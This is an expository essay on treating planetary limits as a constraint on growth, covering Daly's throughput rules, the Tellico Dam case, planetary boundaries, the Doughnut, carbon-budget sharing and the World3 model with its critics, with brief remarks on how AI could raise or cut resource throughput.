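# Sustainability as a constraint on technological civilisation: growth, planetary limits and AI

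## What it means to treat the planet's limits as a constraint

Sustainability is the ability of a society to carry on without wearing out the natural systems that supply it and absorb its waste. Almost every government endorses sustainability, but the endorsement requires little of them. A stricter reading treats the planet's limits as a constraint, so that a civilisation may become as rich and inventive as it likes provided its demands on nature stay below levels it has fixed beforehand. Economists have argued about versions of this idea since the nineteenth century. Artificial intelligence makes the idea more important, because machines that can do much of the world's work might reduce the resources each product requires, increase the number of products, or do both.

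### Sources, sinks and throughput

Every economy takes fish, timber, ore, water and fuel from nature, and all of it eventually goes back as rubbish, gas or heat. Ecological economists, who study the economy as part of the biosphere, call the places that supply resources sources (a forest, an oilfield) and the places that absorb waste sinks (a river, the atmosphere). They call the flow from source to sink throughput. Herman Daly (2006), in *Sustainable Development*, compared throughput to digestion. Textbooks draw the economy as a circulation, like that of blood, and leave throughput out. An animal with a bloodstream but no digestive tract would be a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to run without food.

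A fishery shows why it matters to distinguish a stock, such as the fish in the water, from a flow, such as the yearly catch. Suppose a bay can hold at most 100,000 tonnes of fish. In the simplest model, the stock S grows each year by r × S × (1 − S/K), where K is the most the bay can hold and r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room. If r is 0.4, growth peaks when the bay is half full. The 50,000 tonnes of fish then add 10,000 tonnes a year, and a fleet can take that much indefinitely. If the fleet instead takes 12,000 tonnes a year from the half-full bay, the catch holds steady for thirteen years, so the industry looks healthy to anyone who tracks only the catch. But the stock has more than halved by the tenth year, and in the fourteenth there are too few fish left to supply the full catch. Pumping from an aquifer poses a similar problem, except that rainfall rather than breeding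 replenishes the stock.

Daly (1990), in *Toward Some Operational Principles of Sustainable Development*, turned this reasoning into three rules:

1. Harvest a renewable resource no faster than it regenerates.
2. Emit waste no faster than the receiving ecosystem can absorb it.
3. Deplete a non-renewable resource no faster than renewable substitutes come into being.

The second rule often limits activity before the others do. Daly noted that when coal is burned, the atmosphere's capacity to take up carbon dioxide runs short well before the coal does.

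The third rule needs explaining, since any use of oil leaves less oil. Daly borrowed a method from the economist Salah El Serafy. The owner of a well splits the net receipts into income, which the owner may spend, and capital, which must go into a renewable substitute. The owner sets the split so that when the well runs dry, the substitute yields as much each year as the income part did. If the well lasts n years and the substitute grows at a rate g, the share the owner may spend is 1 − 1/(1 + g)^n. For a twenty-year well, that is about 62% at 5% growth and 33% at 2% growth. Daly left open whether the substitute must do the same job as the oil or could be any renewable asset of equal value, and suggested trying the looser version first.

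The best-known definition of sustainable development is looser still. *Our Common Future* (1987), the report of a UN commission chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, describes development that "meets the needs of the present without compromising" the ability of later generations to meet theirs. The definition contains two ideas: the needs of the world's poor, which take priority, and the limits that technology and social organisation place on what the environment can provide. The commission accepted that "ultimate limits there are". It also called for faster growth in poor countries and expected 3 to 4% a year in rich ones, which it thought nature could bear if that growth used less material and energy. Daly called this a contradiction. He thought a world economy five or ten times larger, which Brundtland later urged, would need a ruinous increase in throughput, however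 efficient it became.

### One dam, judged three ways

Treating the planet's limits as a constraint means maximising output, Y, only among the options that keep damage to nature, D, at or below a limit, L. Someone who treats output as the goal also maximises Y, but without that restriction. Someone who treats damage as a cost maximises Y − pD, where p is the price put on each unit of damage.

The Tellico Dam in Tennessee went through all three treatments within about two years. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, began building it in 1967 to generate power, control floods and attract development. In 1973 a zoologist found a three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood, and a few months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. By January 1977 the TVA had committed about $103 million and needed another $13 to $19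 million, according to *Costs, Alternatives, and Benefits of the Tellico Water Resources Project* (1977), a report by the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. The GAO saw no workable compromise between the dam and the fish in that river.

In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the Endangered Species Act as a constraint. It held that the Act forbade closing the gates of the Tellico Dam, because Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". A lower court had let the project continue after finding that stopping it would lose some $53 million, but the Supreme Court declined to weigh that loss against the survival of a species.

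Congress responded by creating a committee that could grant exemptions, and the committee treated the decision as a trade-off. Its staff compared the reservoir with a plan to let the river run free and found the benefits and costs of the two about equal. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, moved to deny the exemption because the dam's benefits did not "clearly outweigh" those of the alternative (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 1979). The committee therefore agreed with the court, but only because the dam was a poor investment, and a much more valuable dam might have received an exemption. The result also depended on the inputs, since the TVA's own 1968 study, which San José State University presents alongside the committee's, had found the dam worthwhile.

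A planner who cared only about output would have finished the dam, because the money already spent was gone either way and a little more would buy a working reservoir. Yale Scientific's *Little Fish, Big Dam* (2025) recounts how Congress reached the same result in 1979 through a rider on a spending bill.

The fish survived in other rivers, and its later history complicates the case for firm limits. The biologist Thomas Near and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the snail darter was never a separate species, only a population of another darter. Legal Planet's *What Is a Species* (2025) replies that the law can also protect a subspecies or a distinct population, so the case might have ended the same way. Even so, someone has to set the limit and may rely on mistaken science to do it. Governments can also waive the limit. In March 2026 the same committee exempted oil and gas work in the Gulf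 of Mexico from the Act on national security grounds. About 51 Rice's whales remain in the area, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

At Tellico, the Act worked as a veto on a single project, whereas most proposals for planetary limits would cap a total and let projects compete for room beneath it. Daly (2022), in *Ecological Economics in Four Parables*, compared such a cap to the Plimsoll line, the mark on a ship's hull that shows when it is fully loaded. An overloaded ship sinks even if its cargo is well balanced and its cabins are fairly shared. Daly wanted society to set the total first, then decide who owns the rights to it, and leave the rest to the market.

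A high enough price on environmental damage can hold it to the same level as a cap, as long as nothing else changes. If a new technology makes each unit of damage more profitable, damage rises under a fixed price, whereas under a cap only the price of permits rises. Officials could keep adjusting the fixed price in response. The case for a cap is strongest where damage climbs steeply past a point that nobody can locate precisely, because a price set slightly too low would then allow much more damage.

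### The argument and its moral premise

Laid out in steps, the case for the constraint runs as follows.

1. Some natural systems do work that nothing people make can replace.
2. These systems have limits beyond which the risk of large, lasting damage rises.
3. Economic throughput is what presses on them.
4. Technology, left to itself, will not relieve the pressure fast enough.

Therefore, growth should stay within limits that society sets in advance.

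The first premise separates "strong" sustainability from "weak" sustainability, which holds that other capital can replace what nature loses. For the second premise, Earth-system scientists have proposed nine planetary boundaries. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) count seven of these as already crossed. The words "in advance" matter because, as with the fishery, output can look healthy until the stock is nearly gone. *The Limits to Growth* explored this danger with a computer model in 1972.

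Whether growth must stop depends on what "growth" means. Daly defined it as an increase in physical throughput, and called getting more human benefit from the same throughput "development". By that definition, it is nearly a truism that growth on a finite planet must stop. But most people mean growth in GDP, which is measured in money, and the first three premises don't imply that GDP growth must stop. In The Architectural League's *From a Failed-Growth Economy to a Steady-State Economy*, Daly accepted that endless growth would make sense if the economy were growing in some non-physical dimension. Defenders of growth reply that much of it already is non-physical, or could be. The argument against them therefore depends on Premise 4.

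The conclusion also depends on a value judgement, which facts alone cannot establish. Its defenders usually appeal to fairness to later generations, who will live with the damage but have no vote on it. Ordinary discounting gives those people very little weight: at 5% a year, a dollar's worth of harm a century from now counts for less than one cent today. Critics answer that our descendants will probably be richer than we are, so restraint now would mean poorer people making sacrifices for richer ones. This objection is strongest in poor countries, and the Brundtland Commission accepted much of it. The Commission held that concern for equity between generations must extend to equity within each one, and estimated that growth of 3% per person a year was needed to reduce absolute poverty noticeably.

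The argument from fairness depends on irreversibility, however, because greater wealth cannot compensate for losing something that money cannot buy back. A country that leaves a river undammed can still build a dam in twenty years, but later generations cannot recover a species it wipes out. The Brundtland Commission therefore proposed the practical rule that depleting resources should close off as few future options as possible.

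Precaution extends this to harms that nobody has yet identified. Daly's example was Thomas Midgley, the chemist who put lead into petrol and then developed CFCs as a safe refrigerant. CFCs are the better example, because they were neither toxic nor flammable, and nearly fifty years passed before two other chemists worked out that they destroy the ozone layer. Lead is a weak example, since chemists already knew it was a poison and companies sold it anyway. But a society that slows down new technology as a precaution also delays whatever cures and clean energy that technology would have brought.

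### From Mill to the present dispute

John Stuart Mill's *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) contains the oldest classic defence of an economy that stops growing, and it barely mentions ecological danger. Mill agreed with earlier economists that growth must end in a "stationary state" of capital and population, but he was not gloomy about it. He thought there was still room for many more people, but he saw little reason to want a world with every acre farmed and no solitude left, and he hoped that people would "be content to be stationary, long before necessity compels them to it". He thought that knowledge, the arts and machinery could go on improving, and that machinery would at last shorten the working day, which he doubted it had yet done for anyone. He also thought that poorer countries still needed more production. His argument rests on a view of what a good life requires,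 so it stands even if all four premises are false.

In *The Economics of the Coming Spaceship Earth*, Kenneth Boulding (1966) made the physical argument for treating the planet's limits as a constraint. He contrasted a "cowboy economy", which always has open land beyond the last settlement, with a "spaceman economy", in which the Earth has no unlimited reservoir to draw from or dump into. Throughput counts as success in the cowboy economy, whereas people in the spaceman economy try to minimise it and judge success by the condition of what they already have, including their own bodies and minds, so being well fed matters more than eating. Boulding noted that people can in principle recycle matter repeatedly, given enough energy, but cannot recycle energy itself. He had slight doubts about minimising throughput, and wondered whether activity might have some value for its own sake.

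Most writers in the field now hold one of four positions. Post-growth writers, including advocates of degrowth and a steady-state economy, want rich countries to give up GDP growth as a goal. Supporters of green growth think that, with the right incentives and research, output can keep rising while environmental damage falls fast enough; Resources for the Future's *Economic Principles for Spaceship Earth* interprets Boulding along these lines. Ecomodernists expect intensive technology and plentiful clean energy to let people prosper while using less of nature. Longtermists judge policies mainly by their effects on the very distant future, so they care about ecological limits chiefly because these affect civilisation's survival and later prospects.

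AI bears directly on premise 4. Throughput equals output multiplied by throughput per unit of output, and AI could push these two factors in opposite directions. It might reduce throughput per unit by designing lighter materials, running power grids with less waste and finding substitutes for scarce metals. It might also increase output by doing the work of billions of people. If AI halves the resources used per unit and triples the number of units, throughput rises by half. With output growing at 3% a year, resource use per unit must fall by 2.9% a year to hold throughput level. If automation lifted growth to 20%, the required fall would be nearly 17% a year. O'Neill and colleagues expect that under explosive growth, output would rise faster than resource use per unit fell, because cheaper production has usually led people to produce more. They infer this from the record of earlier technologies.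 The growth forecasts they survey range from a few per cent over a decade to growth that keeps accelerating.

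## How planetary boundaries are set and where they stand

The best-known numerical limits on society's demands on nature come from the planetary boundaries framework. The Earth-system scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced it in *A safe operating space for humanity* (2009), and later teams revised it in 2015 and 2023. A planetary boundary is a level of human pressure on an Earth-system process beyond which scientists judge that the risk of large, lasting damage rises. The "safe operating space" is the range of conditions inside all nine boundaries.

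The framework takes as its standard of safety the Holocene, the period of roughly 11,700 years with a fairly steady climate in which people took up farming and built cities. That history shows that Holocene conditions can support a civilisation, but not how far people could move away from them before serious trouble began. The boundaries are attempts to estimate that distance.

### From a process to a number

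Researchers start with a process that helps keep the planet in its Holocene state, such as the climate or nitrogen cycling. They choose a control variable for it, which is a measurable quantity that tracks human pressure on the process. They then use the geological record, models and observations to estimate the range of values over which the risk begins to climb. They place the boundary at the cautious end of that range and a "high-risk line" at the other end, with a zone of increasing risk in between.

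For climate, the main control variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which was about 280 parts per million (ppm) before the industrial revolution. Rockström and colleagues noted that in the distant past the planet was largely free of ice until CO2 fell below about 450 ppm, give or take 100, so a lasting return to that range might melt the polar ice sheets. They set the boundary at the cautious end of the range, 350 ppm. Their 2009 paper put the upper end at 550 ppm, and the 2015 revision lowered it to 450.

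Carbon dioxide in the air passed the 350 ppm boundary in 1987 (Thompson, *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them*, 2026). The latest reading is 425.6 ppm, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026). That is about three-quarters of the way from the boundary to the high-risk line of 450 ppm. The concentration has risen by 15.6 ppm since 2019, according to IIASA's summary of the same research, *IGCC 2025 A Brief for Policy Makers*. At that pace, it would reach 450 ppm around 2035.

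Another control variable for climate, radiative forcing, gives a much worse result. Radiative forcing is the change people have made to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, after subtracting the cooling effect of haze. Its boundary is 1 and its high-risk line is 1.5, and it now stands at 3.1.

The two scales roughly agree at the boundary but not at the high-risk line. By the usual approximation, CO2 at a concentration of C ppm adds 5.35 × ln(C/280) watts per square metre. At 350 ppm it adds 1.2, which is close to the forcing boundary. But CO2 alone reaches the high-risk forcing level of 1.5 watts per square metre at about 371 ppm, far below the high-risk concentration of 450 ppm. The official assessment classes climate as high-risk even though CO2 is still below 450 ppm, so the concentration alone understates the assessed risk.

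### The nine processes

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany coordinates a yearly update, the *Planetary Health Check*. According to the 2026 edition, humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries. The readings below come from *A Living Field Guide* (2026) by Globaïa, the studio that illustrates the reports, and the risk zones come from Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026).

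| Process | Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | 2026 reading | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | CO2 in the air (ppm) | 350 | 450 | 426 | High risk |
| | Radiative forcing (watts per square metre) | 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | about 100 | High risk |
| | Share of plant growth that people take | 10% | 20% | 21% | |
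| Nutrient flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 | High risk |
| | Phosphorus put on fields (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 | |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0 | none set | no figure | High risk |
| Land use | Original forest still standing | 78% | 54% | 64% | Increasing risk |
| Fresh water | Land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% | Increasing risk |
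| | Land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 50% | 22.0% | |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of surface water | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.85 | Increasing risk |
| Aerosols | Difference in haze between the hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | Safe |
| Ozone layer | Thickness (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 286 | Safe |

For forest, aragonite and ozone, the boundary is a minimum, because lower readings mean more damage. Corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells from aragonite, a mineral that forms less readily as the sea absorbs CO2. "Novel entities" are substances, such as plastics and synthetic chemicals, that did not exist in nature. Their boundary is a rule that nobody should release a chemical without adequate testing, rather than an estimate of how much the planet can tolerate.

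The number of crossed boundaries has risen from three in 2009 to four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025. Some of that rise reflects new measurements and definitions. The 2009 paper, for example, set no figure for chemical pollution. The ocean acidification breach also depends on a revised estimate. Acidification lowers the ocean's aragonite saturation, and the boundary is 80% of the pre-industrial level. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar et al., 2025) raised the estimate of that level, which moved the boundary from about 2.75 to 2.86, just above that year's reading of 2.84. The ocean had been growing more acidic throughout, but under the 2023 boundary it would still have counted as safe.

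For the same reason, the readings are hard to compare from one edition to the next. The share of the planet's plant growth taken by people was 30% in the 2025 edition and 21% a year later, but people had not actually cut their use by nearly a third. As Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* explains, each edition rescales its readings with its own definitions, so a reading can change when the planet has not. The trend is clearer in a single consistent series, such as CO2.

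The processes also affect one another, so improvement in one can make another worse. Haze reflects sunlight, and IIASA researchers find that its decline is the main reason warming has sped up since the early 2000s. Cleaner air has moved the aerosol reading away from its boundary but pushed radiative forcing further past its own. Cutting CO2 helps both the climate and the ocean, but recovery would be slow. Globaïa summarises projections by Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues (2025) in which several boundaries stay crossed through 2050 even with ambitious climate policy, changed diets and more efficient use of resources.

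### Boundaries and tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small extra push sets off a large, self-reinforcing change. For example, melting ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more heat and melts more ice. Particular parts of the Earth system, such as the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest, have tipping points. Scientists try to set the boundaries well short of them because nobody knows exactly where they are. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 revision, told Thompson's magazine that crossing a boundary is like having high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

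It might seem reassuring that CO2 passed its boundary almost forty years ago and civilisation has carried on. It is only weak evidence of safety, because some parts of the planet respond over centuries. A proposal by Su, Rockström and colleagues (2026) for a tenth boundary, covering the world's ice, snow and frozen ground, shows how long the delay can be. Globaïa gives their figures. The world has 27.63 million billion tonnes of land ice, slightly more than the proposed minimum of 27.48. But past warming has already committed at least 0.64 of that to melting, which would leave 26.99. The breach has in effect happened, although the ice is still there. (Other researchers have proposed waste heat as a tenth boundary.)

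### The Doughnut

A world of destitute people could stay inside all nine planetary boundaries, so in 2012 the economist Kate Raworth added a minimum standard of living. She drew the two limits as the rings of a doughnut. The outer ring is the set of planetary boundaries, and anything beyond it is ecological overshoot. The inner ring is a set of basic needs, such as food, water, health care and schooling, and people in the hole lack some of these. The target is the space between the two rings.

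*Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* (2025), by Andrew Fanning and Raworth, updates the assessment with 35 indicators tracked from 2000 to 2022. World GDP more than doubled over that period. Deprivation fell, but it would have to fall five times faster to meet everyone's needs by 2030. Ecological overshoot increased, and returning within planetary boundaries by 2050 would require that increase to stop immediately and reverse at nearly twice the rate.

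Overshoot of planetary boundaries and social shortfall are concentrated in different countries. The richest fifth of countries have 15% of the world's people but cause more than 40% of the yearly overshoot, which is at least 2.7 times the world average per person. The poorest two-fifths have 42% of the people and more than 60% of the social shortfall.

Fanning and Raworth conclude that countries should end their dependence on GDP growth. The data fit that view for rich countries, where more output has brought more overshoot and few people lack the basics, but support it much less for poor ones. Deprivation fell while the world economy grew, and a global trend cannot show whether it would have fallen faster or slower with less growth.

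Amsterdam has used the Doughnut to draw up a "City Portrait" that compares the city's social and ecological effects with the two rings, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025). In 2018 Daniel O'Neill and colleagues compared about 150 countries and found that none met its people's basic needs while keeping its resource use at a globally sustainable level.

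### Objections to the boundaries

Some critics object to the word "boundary". Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist argued in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (2012) that six of the nine processes, including land use, nitrogen and biodiversity loss, have no known global threshold. Rockström and colleagues had conceded in 2009 that this was true of several. *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene* notes that scientists have repeatedly debated whether the idea of a global tipping point applies to biodiversity.

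Defenders of the framework reply that a limit can be justified even if damage doesn't rise abruptly beyond it. Towns set speed limits, for example, though the danger of a crash rises smoothly with speed. This is a fair answer, but the case for a strict cap is strongest when damage does rise abruptly. If it rises gradually, a sensible price on the damage would work about as well as a cap, and a small overshoot would matter little.

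Another complaint is that some of the global totals just add up local problems. Fertiliser from farms in the American Midwest drains into the Gulf of Mexico, where it feeds algae that leave part of the water without oxygen each summer. If farmers in Malawi used less fertiliser, the world total would fall, but the Gulf's water would not improve and Malawi would have less food. A global figure can also hide regional damage. Aerosols are inside their boundary because the measure compares the two hemispheres, yet haze over South Asia measures 0.32 against a proposed regional limit of 0.25, and it is weakening the monsoon that the region's farmers depend on.

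The natural remedy is to set local limits as well, as the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists that includes Rockström, did in *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023). It found that people had already exceeded at least two of the regional limits on more than half of the world's land. A government can learn more from local limits about what to do within its own borders, but they lack the simplicity that made the nine global numbers famous. Global totals are still of some use even for nitrogen, because fertilised soil also gives off nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that warms the whole planet wherever it comes from.

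Setting the boundaries cautiously is also a value judgement. Evidence can suggest that the risk from CO2 climbs somewhere between 350 and 450 ppm, but it cannot settle how much of that risk people should accept, as noted in the 2009 paper. The number of boundaries crossed depends partly on this caution. If every boundary were moved out to its high-risk line, the number would fall from seven to four, because land use, fresh water and ocean acidification would no longer count as crossed. Biosphere integrity would still be over the line by one percentage point, and climate and nutrient flows would be far over it.

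Setting limits also involves a value judgement about which harms to prevent. The Earth Commission set one group of limits to keep the planet stable and another to protect people from significant harm. Its climate limit was 1.5°C of warming for keeping the planet stable but only 1°C for protecting people, a level the world has already passed.

### Dividing a global limit

A limit for the whole planet has to be divided before it can guide any one country or company, and there is no scientific rule for dividing it. The 350 ppm boundary leaves no further emissions to divide, because the air is already past it. Governments and researchers therefore usually work with a carbon budget, the amount of CO2 that the world can still emit before warming reaches a given level. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, 130 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's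 *Planet on course to permanently breach 1.5°C* (2026).

Suppose the world shared out that budget among countries, including the United States and India. The United States has 4.2% of the world's people and emits about 4.9 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, 13% of the world total. India has 18% of the people and emits about 3.2 billion tonnes, or 8%.

| Sharing rule | United States (billion tonnes) | India (billion tonnes) |
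|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per person from now on | 5.5 | 23 |
| In proportion to present emissions | 17 | 10 |
| Equal amount per person, counting emissions since 1850 | −350 | 290 |

At present rates, if the emissions budget were divided equally per person, the United States would use up its share in a little over a year and India in about seven years. If the budget were divided in proportion to present emissions, both countries' shares would last a little over three years.

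Counting past emissions changes each country's share greatly. The world has emitted about 1,800 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels since 1850, of which the United States emitted about 430 billion and India about 60 billion. Adding the remaining 130 billion gives a full budget of 1,930 billion tonnes. The American share by population is 81 billion, which the United States has already exceeded by about 350 billion. India could claim another 290 billion, more than twice what is left for the whole world. Countries cannot change what they have already emitted, so this rule could only work through payments between them or by removing CO2 from the air.

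Each rule has a serious argument behind it. Equal shares make sense because nobody owns the atmosphere. The case for letting heavy emitters change more slowly is that people have built homes, factories and jobs around their present use of energy. The case for counting past emissions is that countries that grew rich by burning coal and oil still enjoy the benefits, although most of the people who burned the early coal are dead and did not know the harm they were doing. It is similarly difficult to choose a rule for companies. If shares are based on revenue, a company's share increases as it grows, while basing them on past emissions rewards the companies that polluted most.

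Dividing the total among countries doesn't change it, but a dispute over shares can still lead countries to exceed it, because governments tend to favour the rule that suits them. If the United States claims its share by present emissions and India claims its share by population, their claims add up to 40 billion tonnes. If both used the same rule, their claims would add up to between 27 and 29 billion tonnes, depending on the rule.

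## How growth can overshoot a limit: the World3 model

Even a society that agrees on a limit can pass it by accident, because damage often becomes visible only after years of further growth. In the early 1970s Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model, World3, to study how this might happen to the world economy. They presented it in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The Club of Rome, an association of business leaders and scientists, had commissioned the work.

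### Loops and delays

World3 covers the years 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as a single country. It links population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. For example, factories make the tractors and fertiliser that raise harvests, but they also use up ore and fuel, and their pollution shortens lives and damages farmland.

Growth comes from two reinforcing loops, in which an increase leads to a further increase. More people have more children, who later have children of their own. More factories make more goods, including machines for new factories.

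Balancing loops counteract growth. If food per person falls far enough, death rates rise. As miners exhaust the best ores, each tonne of metal takes more equipment to extract, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. Once investment no longer covers wear and tear, industry shrinks.

These checks act late. Some carcinogens take up to twenty years to make people ill. A population can keep growing for as long as seventy years after families shrink to two children, because so many young people have yet to become parents.

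A small example shows the effect of delay alone. Suppose an industry can operate indefinitely at a size of 100 and has stood at 20 for some time. It grows by the same rule as the fish in the bay, 50% a decade multiplied by the share of room left, and shrinks if it is above 100. In one case its managers know its present size, and in the other their figures are twenty years old.

| Year | Size with current figures | Size with figures twenty years old |
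|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 38 | 39 |
| 40 | 62 | 75 |
| 60 | 84 | 119 |
| 80 | 95 | 136 |
| 100 | 99 | 102 |
| 120 | 100 | 74 |

When the industry relies on old figures, it is already 19% above its sustainable size in year 60 and still growing. It then shrinks to about three-quarters of that size. The limit is fixed in this example, so the industry eventually recovers. But in World3, overshoot can lower the limit, because overworked land erodes.

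A delay does more harm when growth is faster. If the industry could grow by at most 10% a decade, the same twenty-year delay would cause no overshoot. The Club of Rome team compared this to driving, where a slow reaction is dangerous mainly at high speed. The delays would therefore matter more if AI accelerated growth. During a twenty-year delay, an economy growing at 3% a year becomes 1.8 times as large, while one growing at 20% a year becomes 38 times as large.

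### The four main scenarios

The team ran the model under many assumptions, and four of the runs have dominated the debate since. The "standard run" assumes that people keep behaving as they had for the previous century. In 1970 the modelled world has enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use, but use keeps growing. Extraction takes up more and more capital until industry collapses, and farming then collapses too because it depends on industrial supplies.

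The second run doubles the resources to test whether the collapse depended on a pessimistic estimate of the supply. Industry grows for somewhat longer, and then pollution stops it. The extra resources add little time because growth is exponential. If use rises by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at constant use lasts about 60 years, and a 500-year supply lasts about 76.

The comprehensive technology run came at the end of a series in which the team added one remedy at a time. Recycling and pollution control cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter, but food then ran short. Doubling crop yields solved the shortage, but industry soon grew fourfold, which cancelled the cut in pollution. Even with perfect birth control added, eroded land, depleted resources and pollution together ended growth before 2100. The team meant the series to show that an economy that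 escapes one limit by technology alone runs into another.

In the stabilised world, people adopt similar technologies and also deliberately stop population and capital from growing. Births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 investment only replaces worn-out capital. Average income settles at about three times the world average at the time of the study, roughly the European level. The run was meant to show that a comfortable steady state was physically possible. Halting the growth of only population or only capital was not enough to reach it, and delay made it harder to reach. When the team started a less abrupt version of these policies in 2000 instead of 1975, the simulated world used as many resources during the 25-year delay as it would have used by 2100 with the earlier start.

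The team wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction" and left the vertical scales off its graphs. It claimed to know only the general pattern, as one knows that a ball thrown upwards will come down. It also thought the model was meaningless after the peak, since people in a collapsing economy would behave differently. But the book said that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century". This is a conditional forecast, and evidence can count for or against it.

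### Checking the model against the world

In 2008 Graham Turner published an early systematic check of World3, comparing data for 1970 to 2000 with its standard, technology and stabilised runs. He measured how far each run was from the data and how much their rates of change differed. The standard run fitted best, both then and in his 2012 and 2014 updates.

In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington applied Turner's measures to World3-03, the 2004 version of the model, and added the doubled-resources run. She compared each scenario with data on ten variables, ending between 2015 and 2020, and counted how often each came closest, allowing ties. Comprehensive technology came closest for seven variables, doubled resources for six, the standard run for four and the stabilised world for three. For two variables, no scenario was close enough to count.

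One of the two leading scenarios, doubled resources, still ends in collapse. In the 2004 version of the other, comprehensive technology, technology improves by 4% a year and its rising cost causes only a moderate decline.

Herrington's counts do not show which of these scenarios the world is following, because the scenarios hardly diverge before 2020. For example, all four came within 4% of the observed level of human welfare. Comprehensive technology counted as the best fit for that variable only because its error in the recent rate of change was 40%, below the 50% cut-off, while the error for doubled resources was 62%. The standard and doubled-resources runs cannot be told apart on resources, because the comparison uses the fraction of resources remaining, which follows the same curve in both runs.

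Herrington's figures also imply that food per person was already falling in all four scenarios by the end of the data, when the real supply of calories per person was still rising. She did not compare World3 with a simple continuation of past trends, which might have matched decades of growth just as well.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, instead adjusted the model to fit the data. Their program varied 35 parameters in turn, keeping the values that best matched eight data sets covering up to fifty years. The overall error was 0.272, compared with 0.332 for the standard run and 0.347 for the run with doubled resources. The recalibrated model still produces a collapse from lack of resources, with the decline beginning between 2024 and 2030.

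The better fit does not make that date reliable. The fit for food and human welfare was worse than in the standard run, and one of the new values puts labour-force participation at 102%, which is impossible. The data are also poorest for the variables that matter most. Nebel and colleagues used fossil fuel consumption to represent all non-renewable resources and carbon dioxide to represent all pollution, and they acknowledged that this makes the cause of any collapse unclear and its timing unreliable.

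Their dates allow a sharper test than the earlier comparisons. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* compares world vehicle production with the recalibrated curve and finds no sign of the industrial slump expected by 2025. Vehicle production is only one industry, so this is mild evidence against the timing and weaker evidence against the mechanism. So far, the stabilised world scenario fits the data worst, and it isn't clear which of the other three fits best.

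### The economists' objections

Many economists thought World3 collapsed because it left out how people respond to scarcity. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so miners work poorer ores, scrap dealers recycle more and manufacturers switch to aluminium. World3 includes the rising cost of extraction but no prices to prompt these responses. It also combines all non-renewable resources into one stock, so it cannot represent a switch from a scarce metal to a common one. *Limits to the Growth Debate*, written for *Resources* four years after the book appeared, added that the book's resource data were seriously wrong. Later evidence partly supported this criticism. By about 1990 it was clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and Jørgen Randers, one of the original modellers, came to think that pollution would end growth first.

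The economist William Nordhaus had attacked this style of modelling in 1973, objecting that its equations did not come from data. When the team published a sequel, he used a much simpler growth model in *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) to find out which assumptions produced the decline. Suppose population grows by 1% a year, people use up 0.5% of the remaining resources each year, and land and resources each contribute a tenth of output. Population growth then lowers income per person by 0.2% a year, because more people share the same land and resources, and depletion lowers it by another 0.05%. Living standards must fall if technology never improves, but they rise if it adds more than 0.25% a year to productivity. In rich countries it had historically added 1 to 2%.

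The main weakness of the 1972 runs is that they treat each technology as a single improvement rather than a continuing one, so 35 years of growth at 4% cancels even a fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output.

Nordhaus's calculation has its own generous assumption, that labour and machines can always replace scarce resources. It also leaves out pollution, which he treated separately. Suppose each unit of output emits an amount v of some pollutant, nature removes a fraction α of the accumulated stock each year, and catastrophe follows if the stock passes P*. The largest output the world can sustain is then αP*/v, and only a technology that lowers v can raise it. To illustrate, Nordhaus supposed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would be catastrophic and that emissions per unit of output could not fall. World output could then have grown only about a quarter beyond its level in the early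 1990s. He did not think anyone had shown those conditions to be realistic, but he accepted that the dispute was factual and that even perfect prices could not prevent an absolute scarcity.

Jay Forrester, whose earlier model was the basis for World3, replied to Nordhaus's criticism in 1974. According to *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025), he accused Nordhaus of treating curved relationships as straight lines and comparing figures in incompatible units. The World3 modellers, accused of ignoring invention, answered that several of their runs assumed faster technical progress than history had ever shown. Turner later repeated some of the critics' parameter changes and found that they altered the model's path but did not avoid collapse.

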